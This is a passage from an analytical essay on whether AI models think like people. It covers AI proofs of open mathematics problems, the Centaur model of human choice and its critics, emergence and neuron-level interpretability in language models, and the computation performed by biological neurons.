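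To measure the overall pace, djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most mentioned, 32 had been solved in the previous six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025. The previous record was four in a year. Counterexamples, which a machine can sometimes find by trying many cases, made up only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

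Open problems are a good test of the claim that models only interpolate, because mathematicians chose them for their own reasons and no solution existed for a model to store. Blind search can't explain the results either. A proof with just 50 steps and ten options at each would leave 10⁵⁰ sequences to try, but Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's results took an average of about three hours of ordinary computing each. The model must have been very good at picking promising steps. It made no progress on about nine problems in ten, but people had not solved those either.

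A sceptic can still reply, with some truth, that the new proofs recombine old techniques. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different field. Sauer found it in OpenAI's "deeply creative" solutions to two almost unrelated problems. But Sauer also repeats the common saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks that they reuse. If carrying a known technique into a distant field counts as interpolation, then much human mathematics is interpolation too, and the term doesn't distinguish models from people.

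The proofs still do not show that the models think as mathematicians do. A proof is an output, like the answer 84, and checking it by computer confirms that each step follows but does not show how anyone found it. Pagel (2026) notes in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that the formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis runs to 17 million lines of code. OpenAI published its prompts and a compressed summary of the model's attempts for only ten of its results. Even complete transcripts would have the weaknesses of other written reasoning, and circuit tracing has so far worked best on short prompts. Neuroscientists also do not know how a brain finds a proof, so the human side of the comparison is missing too.

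Finding proofs is only part of what mathematicians do. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis recalls a result whose exact statement and proof were straightforward. The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and finding the concepts that made it easy to express. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue that a proof becomes mathematical knowledge only when people have read, criticised and absorbed it. But their argument concerns what a community understands, and a proof that nobody has read could still have come from a very human process of discovery.

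Comparing which problems are hard for models and for people would give better evidence. One of the October results hints at a difference. The Riemann hypothesis places all the important zeros of a certain function on a single line, and the model proved that none of them lies beyond a fixed distance from it. Leech and colleagues quote the mathematician Frank Calegari as saying that nobody had imagined proving this without also proving the full hypothesis. A single surprise could be luck, but OpenAI's 4,000 attempts would allow a proper test. Specialists could rate the problems for difficulty without knowing the outcomes. If the model had solved many they rated "hopeless" and failed on many they rated "easy", that would suggest that it searches for proofs differently from people.

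## Predicting human choices

Many of the choices that psychologists study have no correct answer. Someone playing two slot machines, for example, has to decide whether to stay with the one that has paid well or find out more about the other. A model of such choices has to predict what people do, including their habits and mistakes. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata et al., 2025) presents Centaur, a language model that makes such predictions for a very wide range of experiments.

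### How Centaur works

The researchers made Centaur by further training Llama 3.1, a 70-billion-parameter language model from Meta, on Psych-101, their collection of 160 psychology experiments in text form. More than 60,000 people made over 10 million choices in these experiments. Each text contains the instructions and then a record of one person's session, such as which slot machine the person chose each time and what it paid. Only the tokens for the person's choices counted towards the training loss, so Centaur learned to predict choices and not descriptions of the game.

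This training added very little to the model. The researchers kept Llama's weights fixed and gave each layer a small correction:

output = XW + αXL₁L₂

Here X is the layer's input, W is its original grid of weights, L₁ and L₂ are two thin grids learned from Psych-101, and α sets the size of the correction. If W has 8,192 rows and columns, it contains about 67 million weights, while L₁ and L₂, at 8 numbers wide, contain 131,072 together. The corrections across all layers had 0.15% as many parameters as Llama.

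Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. Before each choice, Centaur received everything the person had seen and done so far. The researchers scored its predictions with the loss used to train language models, averaged over the choices. Lower scores are better, and giving two options equal probability scores 0.69. They compared Centaur with 14 existing models that psychologists and statisticians had designed for particular kinds of task.

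| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, average | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | None |

A loss of 0.44 means that Centaur typically gave people's actual choices a probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for the specialised models. Centaur did better in all but one experiment. The comparison somewhat favours Centaur, because it can adjust to each person using the record of the session, while each specialised model had to use the same settings for everyone. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) points out that psychologists usually fit these models to each person separately.

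The last three rows of the table test Centaur on experiments that were not in its training data. In the "two-step task", people choose a spaceship that usually flies to one planet but sometimes to another, and then choose an alien there who may give them treasure. Centaur had trained on this version and still predicted people's choices when magic carpets replaced the spaceships. The game with three slot machines was closer to the training data, since Psych-101 includes games with two machines and with more than three. The specialised model did badly on it partly because its settings came from a game with two machines. The researchers had left logical reasoning out of the training data entirely. Language models often fail on altered versions of familiar puzzles, so these results are impressive.

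Centaur's activations also predicted brain activity during the two-step task better than Llama's did, although its training included no brain recordings. The match was best in the left motor cortex, which controls the right hand that participants used to press the buttons. Some of the improvement may therefore come just from predicting which button a person was about to press.

Binz and colleagues conclude that researchers can discover models that capture human behaviour across many domains. They call Centaur a foundation model of human cognition, but say the next step is to turn it into a unified theory of cognition.

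### Predictions without a task

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur needs information about the task to predict people's choices. They took the four tasks on which it had predicted people best and changed the input in three ways. In one version, they told it to always answer J, regardless of the rest of the text.

| What Centaur received | Tasks on which it beat the specialised models |
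|---|---|
| True instructions and the record of the session | 4 of 4 |
| The record without instructions | 4 of 4 |
| The record with the instruction to answer J | 4 of 4 |
| Only the sequence of choices | 2 of 4 |

Centaur therefore won 10 of the 12 comparisons without the proper instructions. It still did significantly better with the original text on all four tasks, so the instructions and the record do affect its predictions. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

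The instruction to answer J is weak evidence for this. The record showed that the person clearly wasn't pressing J every time, and Centaur had to predict that person's choices. A human observer with the same record would ignore the instruction too. The record alone also contains much information about the task, such as how many points each choice earned. The last row is more worrying, because a string of letters alone contains no task.

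Habits can explain how a string of letters is enough. Suppose someone repeats their previous choice nine times out of ten. A model that gives a repeat a probability of 90% will have an average loss of

−0.9 × log 0.9 − 0.1 × log 0.1 ≈ 0.33

which is far better than a coin toss, and the model needs no information about the game or its rewards. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, attribute much of Centaur's advantage to patterns of this kind. In their tests, it beat the specialised models even without a task, but did worse than they did on some tasks when it had no earlier choices to go on. Binz and colleagues had found something similar in two experiments. When Centaur had to predict each choice separately, it only matched the specialised models.

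People do have these habits, and a specialised model that leaves them out misses part of human behaviour. But psychologists designed the tasks to study how people learn from rewards and weigh risks, and a good score that comes mostly from repetition is little evidence about either.

### Centaur as a participant

The habit model would also imitate a person very poorly. Namazova and colleagues describe a game in which one slot machine pays 80% of the time and the other 20%, until the two swap halfway through. A model that predicts repeats will get nearly all of a person's choices right and miss only the switch. But if it plays by itself, it will tend to keep choosing the same machine long after the two have swapped.

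Namazova and colleagues therefore had Centaur play three games, feeding its own choices back to it. In one game, Centaur was better than ordinary Llama at predicting a simulated learner's choices, but when it played the game itself, it changed its choices less than Llama did after the machines swapped. In some runs it never switched. They also gave it a card-sorting test that was not in its training data, in which players must work out a hidden rule and notice when it changes. Centaur made many more errors than people do, both by sticking to the old rule and by losing track of the right one.

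Namazova and colleagues' results for the third game conflict with those of the original paper by Binz and colleagues. After four rounds in which the experimenter picks the slot machine, people choose freely for either one more round or six. People with six rounds left explore more, because they have time to use what they find out. Namazova and colleagues report that Centaur showed no such effect. Binz and colleagues had found that it explored about as much as people did and earned similar rewards (an average of 54.1, against 52.8 for people). The two groups used different measures. Binz and colleagues estimated how strongly each player favored a machine they knew less about, while Namazova's group counted how often players chose the better machine. Future work should apply both measures to the same simulated games.

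Jeffrey Bowers, who also criticised the claims about vision networks, tested whether Centaur had human limits. Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025), a reprint of a *Science* news story, reports that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits in Bowers's tests, while people commonly recall about seven. Researchers could also prompt it to respond in one millisecond, which no person could do. Peters (2025), in *Large-scale models*, a lecture at the University of Edinburgh, reports that in a later version of the work the limit for perfect recall was lower, at 64 items. Centaur recalled either a whole list or none of it, whereas people usually remember some items and forget others.

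The one-millisecond result is weaker evidence about mechanism than the memory result. Centaur produces text, so its reaction time was presumably a number it wrote rather than a timed button press. As for memory, a transformer's attention can reach any earlier token, so nothing in the design limits Centaur to seven digits. It could learn to imitate forgetting from records of people who forget, but the imitation seems to fail on lists unlike those in its training data. Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Centaur: A model without a theory* that the model lacks even the most basic constraints on human cognition.

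### Similar scores by other means

Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, tried to match Centaur's predictions in the two-step task with systems not designed to work as people do. They took five general-purpose language models, none of them trained on Psych-101, and gave each a searchable file about the task's rewards. The systems' losses ranged from 0.54 to 0.58, compared with 0.51 for Centaur and 0.61 for the specialised model.

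Four of the five systems did significantly worse than Centaur in an approximate statistical test, and the experiment covered only one task. Da Pelo and colleagues also had to estimate the probabilities by asking each system the same question 150 times. More importantly, the file listed the reward each alien would give on the current turn, which the human players couldn't know. When the researchers withheld this information from two of the systems, their losses rose to 0.67 and 0.69, about the same as guessing.

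However, the flaw shows that a low loss does not guarantee that a system learns in a human way. A system that could look up the payoffs scored better than a specialised model that, like people, had to learn them from experience.

Da Pelo and colleagues also compared Centaur's design with how psychologists believe people do this task. In that account, people adjust the value of an option after each reward, plan using their knowledge of which spaceship goes where, and hold only a few items in mind. Centaur keeps earlier events available, but its weights stay fixed during a game and its memory has no comparable limit. Da Pelo and colleagues judged that it met only one of four requirements.

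They seem right about memory, but their conclusion about learning goes beyond the evidence. A network with fixed weights can still update an estimate in its activations, as the transformers that tracked a hidden state did. Centaur might keep a running value for each alien in the same way. Researchers could use a probe to look for these values, then change them and check whether Centaur's next choice changes too. Until someone does this, we don't know whether Centaur learns within a game using anything like a prediction error.

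### From Centaur to a theory

One complaint about Centaur is that prediction is not explanation. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) puts this more strongly, calling Centaur a model of behaviour without cognition. Binz and colleagues partly answer the complaint in their original paper, where they use Centaur to improve a theory that people can read. Live Science asked them about later criticism but had received no response when it published Hughes's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*.

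In the experiment the researchers chose, people decided between two products that four experts had rated good or bad. Some experts were more reliable than others. The researchers gave the records to DeepSeek-R1, another language model, which generated the rule that people pick the product with more good ratings and follow the most reliable expert if there is a tie. They then looked at choices that Centaur predicted well but this rule did not. In all of them, people had chosen the product with fewer good ratings because a more reliable expert had rated it good.

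The researchers therefore replaced the strict rule with a weighted mixture:

score = σ × (ratings weighted by reliability) + (1 − σ) × (number of good ratings)

The best expert's rating counts 1 in the first term, and the others count ½, ¼ and ⅛. Suppose the first and fourth experts like product A, and everyone except the first likes product B. A gets 1.125 in the first term and 2 in the second, while B gets 0.875 and 3. A person will prefer A if σ is above 0.8. This small model fitted the choices as well as Centaur did. It scored 71.7 on a measure where lower is better, compared with 72.5 for Centaur and 181.7 for the strict rule.

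The explanation here is the formula, a hypothesis about how people combine two considerations. The researchers used Centaur only to find where their first attempt was incomplete. This is a good use for an accurate predictor, and it doesn't require Centaur to share any mechanism with people.

### Whether human behaviour is learnable

Centaur's developers plan to add more kinds of experiment and more information about each participant. In 2024 Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues argued that this general approach cannot reach human-like behaviour. They accept that a machine with human-like cognition is possible in principle, but claim to have proved that learning one from data is computationally intractable. A problem is intractable if no method can solve it in time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size.

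They call the problem AI-by-Learning. An engineer can draw examples from a distribution D, each of which pairs a situation s with something a person might do in it. Let B be the set of all possible behaviours and Bₛ the set of those that are human-like in situation s. The engineer has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, such that

P(A(s) is in Bₛ) ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n)

The fraction is the chance that a behaviour picked at random would be human-like, n is the size of the situation, and ε(n) is a margin that may be small. The program therefore only has to do slightly better than chance. The examples also contain no errors, which makes the engineer's job easier than that of anyone in a real laboratory.

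The proof shows that an efficient way of doing this would also solve a problem that is known to be hard. In the hard problem, we receive samples that pair a string x with a single bit y, and a guarantee that one of two things is true. Either some program of length K or less gets y from x every time, or no program of that length does noticeably better than a coin toss. We have to say which. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is NP-hard, which means roughly that it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. An efficient learner would solve it in four steps:

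1. Treat each x as a situation and each y as what a person did in it.
2. Run the learner on the samples to get a program.
3. Test that program on new samples.
4. If it clearly beats a coin toss, a perfect program exists, and if repeated attempts all fail, none does.

Nearly all computer scientists believe that no efficient algorithm, even a randomized one, can solve NP-hard problems. If they are right, the efficient learner can't exist either.

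Michael Guerzhoy objected, also in 2024, that the proof's first step makes an unjustified assumption by treating any distribution of x and y as if it were human behaviour. Hirahara's result shows that a learner can't handle every possible distribution, but it doesn't show that human behaviour is one of the hard cases. Finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities is also NP-hard in general, but it is trivial if all the cities lie along one straight road.

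This objection seems decisive against the proof as it stands. The proof uses no facts about people, so the same argument would imply that learning to label photographs is intractable. Guerzhoy adds that a repaired proof would need to define "human-like" precisely and consider the inductive biases of particular learning systems, meaning their tendency to find some patterns more easily than others. A defender could correctly reply that nobody has proved human behaviour easy to learn, but that leaves the question open.

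Centaur gives Guerzhoy some support, since it shows that human choices contain patterns a network can learn, even if many are simple habits. But it covers a limited set of laboratory tasks, so it can't refute a claim about how the difficulty grows as situations get larger. The formal problem also sets no conditions on how the program works, so even if we knew what machines can learn, we still wouldn't know whether they learn our mechanisms.

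## Emergence and compact explanation

A trained network's weights are a complete description of what it does, but a list of billions of numbers explains very little. Complexity scientists, who study systems with many interacting parts, want to know when such a system also has a short description that predicts its behaviour. A litre of water contains about 3 × 10²⁵ molecules, each with its own position and velocity. An engineer who wants to know how the water will flow through a pipe can ignore all of them and work with a few quantities, such as pressure and density. Replacing many details with a few variables that still predict what the system will do is called coarse-graining. The variables "screen off" the details if knowing the details as well would hardly change the prediction:

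P(future | coarse variables and details) ≈ P(future | coarse variables)

In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) use "emergence" to mean the appearance of an organisation that allows a compact description. A belief that summarises a thousand coin tosses in one number is a small example. They argue that most AI researchers use the word to mean something else.

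### Abilities that appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. The standard example is three-digit addition in the GPT-3 family. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) reports that models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right, while a model with 13 billion got 8% and one with 175 billion got 80%. Loss on general text falls smoothly as models grow, so it does not help predict such a jump.

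In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, who also led the critique of the grid-cell networks, argued with Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer, the model gets each digit right with probability p, and its mistakes are independent. It gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵:

| Accuracy on each digit | Accuracy on the whole answer |
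|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 |
| 0.98 | 0.90 |

Steady improvement in getting each digit of an answer right looks like a sudden leap if only perfect answers count. When Schaeffer's group rescored GPT-3's arithmetic to give partial credit, the performance curves became much smoother.

In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) object that partial credit is a poor measure of arithmetic. A model that answers 2724 instead of 9724 gets only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. This is a fair criticism of the metric, but anyone who had tracked accuracy on individual digits could still have predicted the improvement.

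Other sudden improvements still appear when the scoring method changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports results on multiple-choice exams scored by the probability a model gave to the right option, not just by whether it chose it. The models stayed near chance until their loss on ordinary text fell below a certain value, and then began to improve.

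A 2026 experiment by Zhao and colleagues, which Berti and colleagues describe, may reconcile the two sides. Zhao's team trained at least 200 small transformers at each of several sizes, with different random starting points, on tasks such as counting. Near the critical size, some runs succeeded and others failed, with few in between, but the share of successful runs rose smoothly with size. A developer who trains only one model at each size will therefore see a sudden jump in performance, while the average of many runs will show a gradual rise. This could also be why Sun and Wang found no sharp transitions in 2025 when they analysed the scores of more than 5,000 public models on 12 benchmarks.

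Krakauer and colleagues judge emergence by whether the network has reorganised itself so that a shorter description of it now works, not by the shape of the curve. A program that lacks its final loop may do nothing useful and then work perfectly once the programmer adds the loop, but nobody would call this emergence. Emergence also doesn't require a jump, since fluid dynamics would be just as good a theory if water became a fluid gradually.

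### The five conditions

Krakauer and colleagues list five conditions and apply the word "emergence" when at least some of them hold. They also discuss possible cases in neural networks:

| Condition | What it requires | Possible case |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Adding parts of the same kind produces a new organisation with a shorter description | The weights of an image network change their statistical pattern at the point where its test errors peak |
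| Criticality | A rapid change, like freezing, produces an organisation that needs a new description | A language model's loss drops suddenly as it acquires an internal structure for syntax |
| Compression | The system works with a compressed internal model | Othello-GPT's internal board |
| Novel bases | The system finds a small "alphabet" of elements for encoding regularities | Some units in a small transformer represent abstractions |
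| Generalisation | What the system learned for one task helps with different tasks | Language models extend number series from physical systems without special training |

They consider the evidence for language models suggestive but incomplete. They call the evidence that Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board causes its moves weak. That seems too cautious, since editing the representation changed the moves. Their doubt about compression is better founded, because a representation that depends on a large collection of local rules is not very compressed.

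They set a higher bar for claiming emergence in language models than in crystals. Quartz produces a voltage when squeezed, although no single atom does this and nobody designed it to. They call this "knowledge-out" emergence, because complicated behaviour comes from simple parts following simple rules. Brains, economies and language models are "knowledge-in" systems, which take their structure from a complicated environment and adjust each part separately. A language model might add well because it has found a compact method, or because training has in effect programmed it case by case. Both would produce the same answers, so researchers have to examine the model's internal workings to tell which it uses.

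This is the strongest part of their argument, but it applies equally to people. A brain is a knowledge-in system too, and most of their evidence for emergence in human thought comes from what people produce, such as the laws of physics and everyday predictions of what others will do based on their beliefs and desires. If these products are good evidence of compact ideas in people, similar products should be at least some evidence of them in models. Otherwise, we know much less about human thought than the argument assumes.

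### Neurons with one job

When Krakauer and colleagues wrote, there was a particular reason to doubt that language models met the fourth condition. Researchers had looked for an alphabet in the most obvious place, a network's individual hidden units, or neurons, and had not found a clear one. A famous neuron in an image network, for example, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores the concepts as overlapping combinations of neurons. For instance, two neurons could store three concepts as directions 120 degrees apart, and neither neuron would correspond to a single concept.

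In the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, who had helped introduce this explanation, rejected it for the original image network. According to a report on the essay by the news site Newsroom America (2026), Cammarata now thinks the famous neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars share. Other apparent mixtures come from neurons whose responses extend to related inputs during training. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", later to the abbreviation "diy", and eventually to the phrase "do it yourself", where the two letters are never adjacent.

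Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activity separately, and the figures depend on what counts as a single job. He presents the whole account as a working hypothesis. He also found that smaller versions of image networks use coarser concepts. For example, a small network may have one neuron for cars where a large one has neurons for many kinds of car.

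Researchers at Anthropic reached a similar conclusion by studying how neurons affect a model's output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in a Llama model that makes the word "John" more likely in two unrelated contexts, a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, the neuron seems to have no single function, but its effect on the output is the same in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* reports that further training reuses functions that neurons already had, as one would expect if neurons work like letters of an alphabet that can be combined into new words.

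Neurons give a compact description of a model's computation only if few are needed at a time. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay, switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied in another Qwen model, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. But inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss in 23 models and found that larger models need more neurons per token, although a smaller share of their total. The smallest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needed about 14,000 neurons per token, and the largest about 286,000. The description therefore grows with the model, whereas predicting how water flows takes no more variables when there is more water.

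The neuron findings therefore support the fourth condition only in part. They suggest that language models combine and reuse legible elements, but they don't supply a few variables that screen off the rest. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, one of several researchers who found Cammarata's essay too optimistic, wrote that people understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Cammarata agrees that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

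The findings are also relevant to the suspicion that ordinary training leaves networks fractured and entangled, as it did with the trained skull network. Neurons that each serve one function are evidence against entanglement, in which unrelated things interfere with each other, but not against fracture. A model could have hundreds of such neurons, each handling one small range of sums, and still have no general method of adding.

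### More with less

Krakauer and colleagues would not call a language model intelligent just because it had emergent capabilities. They define emergent intelligence as the internal use of coarse-grainings to solve a broad range of problems. Their main example is the inverse-square law:

strength = k / r²

Here r is the distance from a source and k is a constant that depends on the source. Doubling the distance cuts the strength to a quarter. Physicists use this one idea, with small changes, for gravity, electric forces and sound. A calculator contains many efficient procedures, but it can't adapt one to make another. Krakauer and colleagues say that intelligence does "more with less", whereas a growing collection of separate skills does "more with more". They think language models are probably closer to such a collection.

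This treats efficiency as part of intelligence, which is questionable. We need compact ideas partly because we remember so little, and Krakauer and colleagues describe compact solutions as the hallmark of intelligence for "our cognitively limited species". Suppose a Martian remembered millions of solved physics problems and handled each new one by adjusting the closest match. It would be strange to call the Martian unintelligent, though we might find its method inelegant. Energy use is an even worse criterion, because someone whose brain needed twice as much food to reach the same thoughts would not be half as intelligent.

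Any system that handles new cases needs some compression, because no list could cover them all. Compression beyond that minimum seems to be a feature of human intelligence rather than a requirement for intelligence in general. It still matters when comparing mechanisms, because applying one general idea is a different algorithm from applying a thousand special rules.

The claim that models only accumulate separate skills also predates the mathematical results of 2026. One mathematician recognised a favourite trick in OpenAI's solutions to two almost unrelated problems, much like the reuse of the inverse-square law.

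### Learning from one instruction

Krakauer and colleagues give one example of human intelligence that includes a measurement of the brain, from a 2024 study of the hippocampus by Hristos Courellis and colleagues. People and monkeys can learn two sets of arbitrary pairings between symbols, where a hidden context determines which set applies. After much trial and error, the activity of a large group of neurons takes on a pattern that represents the context, so the learner can infer which pairings apply. A spoken explanation can produce the same pattern in a person within minutes. Krakauer and colleagues take this to mean that understanding a sentence can reorganise a neural network, and say that nobody has yet demonstrated such a change in a language model.

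Krakauer and colleagues want evidence of a new internal organisation, so it is not enough to reply that language models routinely follow new instructions. A model can play an invented game as soon as a prompt explains the rules, without any change to its weights, but this shows only how the model behaves.

Part of that evidence now exists. Berti and colleagues describe 2025 experiments in which Yang and colleagues gave language models short sequences that followed a pattern such as ABA or ABB. Attention heads in the early layers converted the words into abstract variables, heads in the middle layers continued the pattern, and later heads turned the predicted variable back into a word. A simple decoder identified from the activations whether a word stood for A or B with more than 98% accuracy, even for words the researchers had not used to fit it. The mechanism appeared in models from three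 families but not robustly in the older and smaller GPT-2 models, which did poorly on the task. A variable that stays the same whatever word fills it is a good example of a coarse-graining that a model uses internally.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, report a related division inside Anthropic's models. The model can report, adjust and flexibly reason with a small set of internal representations, while a much larger amount of processing happens automatically. This too resembles using a few coarse variables internally.

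However, Yang's models learned their patterns from examples, and the challenge was about instructions. A direct test would present the hippocampus task as text to two copies of a model. One copy would get many examples of the pairings, and the other would get a sentence explaining the hidden context. The challenge would be met if a probe fitted to the first copy's activations could decode the context from the second's, and if changing that representation changed the answers.

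One remaining difference would be that a person can remember the explanation the next day, while a language model loses the new organisation when the prompt is gone, unless someone stores the text or trains the model on it. This is a difference in how the two retain what they have learned, and it doesn't show that the model failed to understand the instruction while the prompt was present.

### Whether people do more with less

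The comparison also assumes that people usually think with a few general ideas. Kilov (2026) denies this in *Emergence is Overrated*, drawing on decades of research in psychology. In a 1980 experiment, Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak asked people how to destroy a stomach tumour with rays when any ray strong enough to kill the tumour would also kill the healthy tissue in its path. The answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Some participants had first read about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along different roads. When nobody told them the story was relevant, only 3 out of 15 found the solution.

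Experts are often no better at transferring what they know. Radiologists, who search images for a living, were no faster than other people at finding Waldo. Chess masters remember positions from real games far better than beginners do, but lose most of this advantage when the pieces are placed at random. When researchers changed the rules of bridge, the best players had the most trouble adapting. Kilov concludes that experts seem flexible mainly because they have seen so many situations before, and that a machine made of millions of narrow skills could therefore count as generally intelligent.

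Kilov accepts that the inverse-square law is a real case of doing more with less, but suggests that scientists who find several such ideas may just be lucky. He says that if 10,000 people each toss a coin 20 times, about ten will get 15 or more heads. The correct number is about 200, which strengthens his point. But luck could explain only who discovers a unifying idea. Once someone has written down the inverse-square law, other people can learn it from a single line and apply it to problems its discoverer never considered.

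The tumour experiment also supports Krakauer and colleagues more than Kilov allows. In other versions, the experimenters told people to use the story as a hint, and 76% to 100% of them found at least part of the solution. People often fail to notice an analogy, but a one-sentence hint is usually enough for them to use it. Hints worked less well in a later experiment on mathematical problems, where only 50% to 68% of students succeeded even after they had been told which numbers corresponded.

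Human thinking therefore seems to combine many narrow skills with an ability to apply a general idea, especially when someone points it out. Kilov is right that narrow skills cannot disqualify a machine from being intelligent, since they would disqualify most people too, but a model's narrow skills may still work differently from ours. A pattern of errors that Kilov mentions could help to decide whether they do. When four chess puzzles in a row had the same kind of solution, experts tried it again on the fifth and missed a better solution that weaker players found. Researchers could give language models a similar series of problems and see whether the models that are best at the first four are also the most likely to miss the better solution to the fifth.

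## Neurons, bodies and living systems

A coarse description of a brain leaves out most of its biology, and some critics of artificial networks think it leaves out what makes cognition work. Neuroscientists have not settled this, and in The Transmitter's *Brains aren’t computational machines, so what are they?* (2026), two of them and a philosopher debate whether brains compute cognition at all. The critics say that real neurons do far more than artificial units, that brains evolved to run bodies, and that bodies are alive. Each of these facts might change the computation or only how the brain implements it. One way to find out is to replace the biological part with something simpler and see whether the system's errors, timing or learning change.

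### What a single neuron can compute

Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025) traces artificial networks back to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the neuron as a logic device that is either on or off. A unit in a modern network can take values in between, but it still adds up its weighted inputs and applies a fixed function. A neuron in the cortex receives thousands of inputs along its dendrites, which process them before the cell body does.

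Some human dendrites, for example, respond when either of two groups of inputs is active but not when both are. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* compares this to the logical operation XOR, or "exclusive or". A single artificial unit that fires when its weighted sum is above zero can't do this. With weights w₁ and w₂ and a constant b, it would have to meet four conditions:

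- It is silent without input: b ≤ 0
- It fires for X alone: w₁ + b > 0
- It fires for Y alone: w₂ + b > 0
- It is silent for X and Y together: w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. Since b is zero or negative, w₁ + w₂ + b must also be above zero, which contradicts the last condition. Three units can manage it, however. If f turns negative numbers into zero, two units can compute f(X + Y) and f(X + Y − 1), and the output unit can subtract twice the latter from the former:

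| X | Y | f(X + Y) | f(X + Y − 1) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A dendrite can therefore perform the computation of a small network. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, measured how large a network is needed to reproduce the output of a whole neuron. They fed random inputs to a detailed simulation of a neuron from a rat's cortex and trained networks to predict its output at each millisecond. A single hidden unit was enough for a very simple textbook model of a neuron, but the detailed simulation needed seven layers of 128 units (896 in total). That network explained 94.6% of the variation in the cell body's voltage. The final version of the study, published in 2021 under the same title, gives a range of five to eight layers and reports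 that the network also worked well on inputs far outside its training data.

Most of this complexity came from NMDA receptors. These let in more current when the voltage around them is already raised, so active synapses close together on a dendrite strengthen one another's effects. Without these receptors in the simulation, a network with one hidden layer was enough.

The network that imitated the neuron was made of ordinary artificial units, so the result suggests that we should compare a neuron with hundreds of units instead of one, not that neurons perform a kind of computation that artificial networks lack. The number of layers needed depends on what is being predicted and on the kind of model. *Dendrites and Efficiency* describes a 2003 study in which Panayiota Poirazi and Bartlett Mel needed only two layers to predict a neuron's average firing rate. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*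 (2023) presents a compact recurrent model with a slowly fading memory that also learns to imitate the detailed neuron.

This study simulated a neuron with random inputs, so it shows what such a neuron could do but not what it does in a living brain. ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, from the team's brain research centre in Jerusalem, leaves open which of these capabilities the brain uses. To find out, researchers could model a circuit whose behaviour they know well, replace each detailed neuron with a single unit and retrain the model. If it still made the same errors and learned at the same rate, the dendrites would be an implementation detail for that circuit. Dendrites could matter more for learning than for skills already learned, since some proposals for how brains learn use them to keep error signals separate from sensory signals.

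### Chemistry, cell types and energy

Neurons also communicate through chemicals that spread widely and act slowly. The philosopher Olkowski, in *The brain is not a computer*, argues that this signalling is too complex, too slow and too entangled with the body to reduce to yes-or-no logic. But a computer can represent a slowly changing concentration as precisely as we like by using more binary digits, as weather forecasts do with air pressure, so this is not a good reason to deny that a computer could do the same.

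Chemical signals may still change which algorithm a circuit runs. Eve Marder and other neuroscientists have studied a group of about 30 neurons that controls a crab's stomach, and found that different chemicals make the same neurons produce different rhythms. A wiring diagram therefore can't tell us what the circuit will do. A very simple way to add such a signal to an artificial unit is to let it control a gain g:

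output = f(g × (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ) + b)

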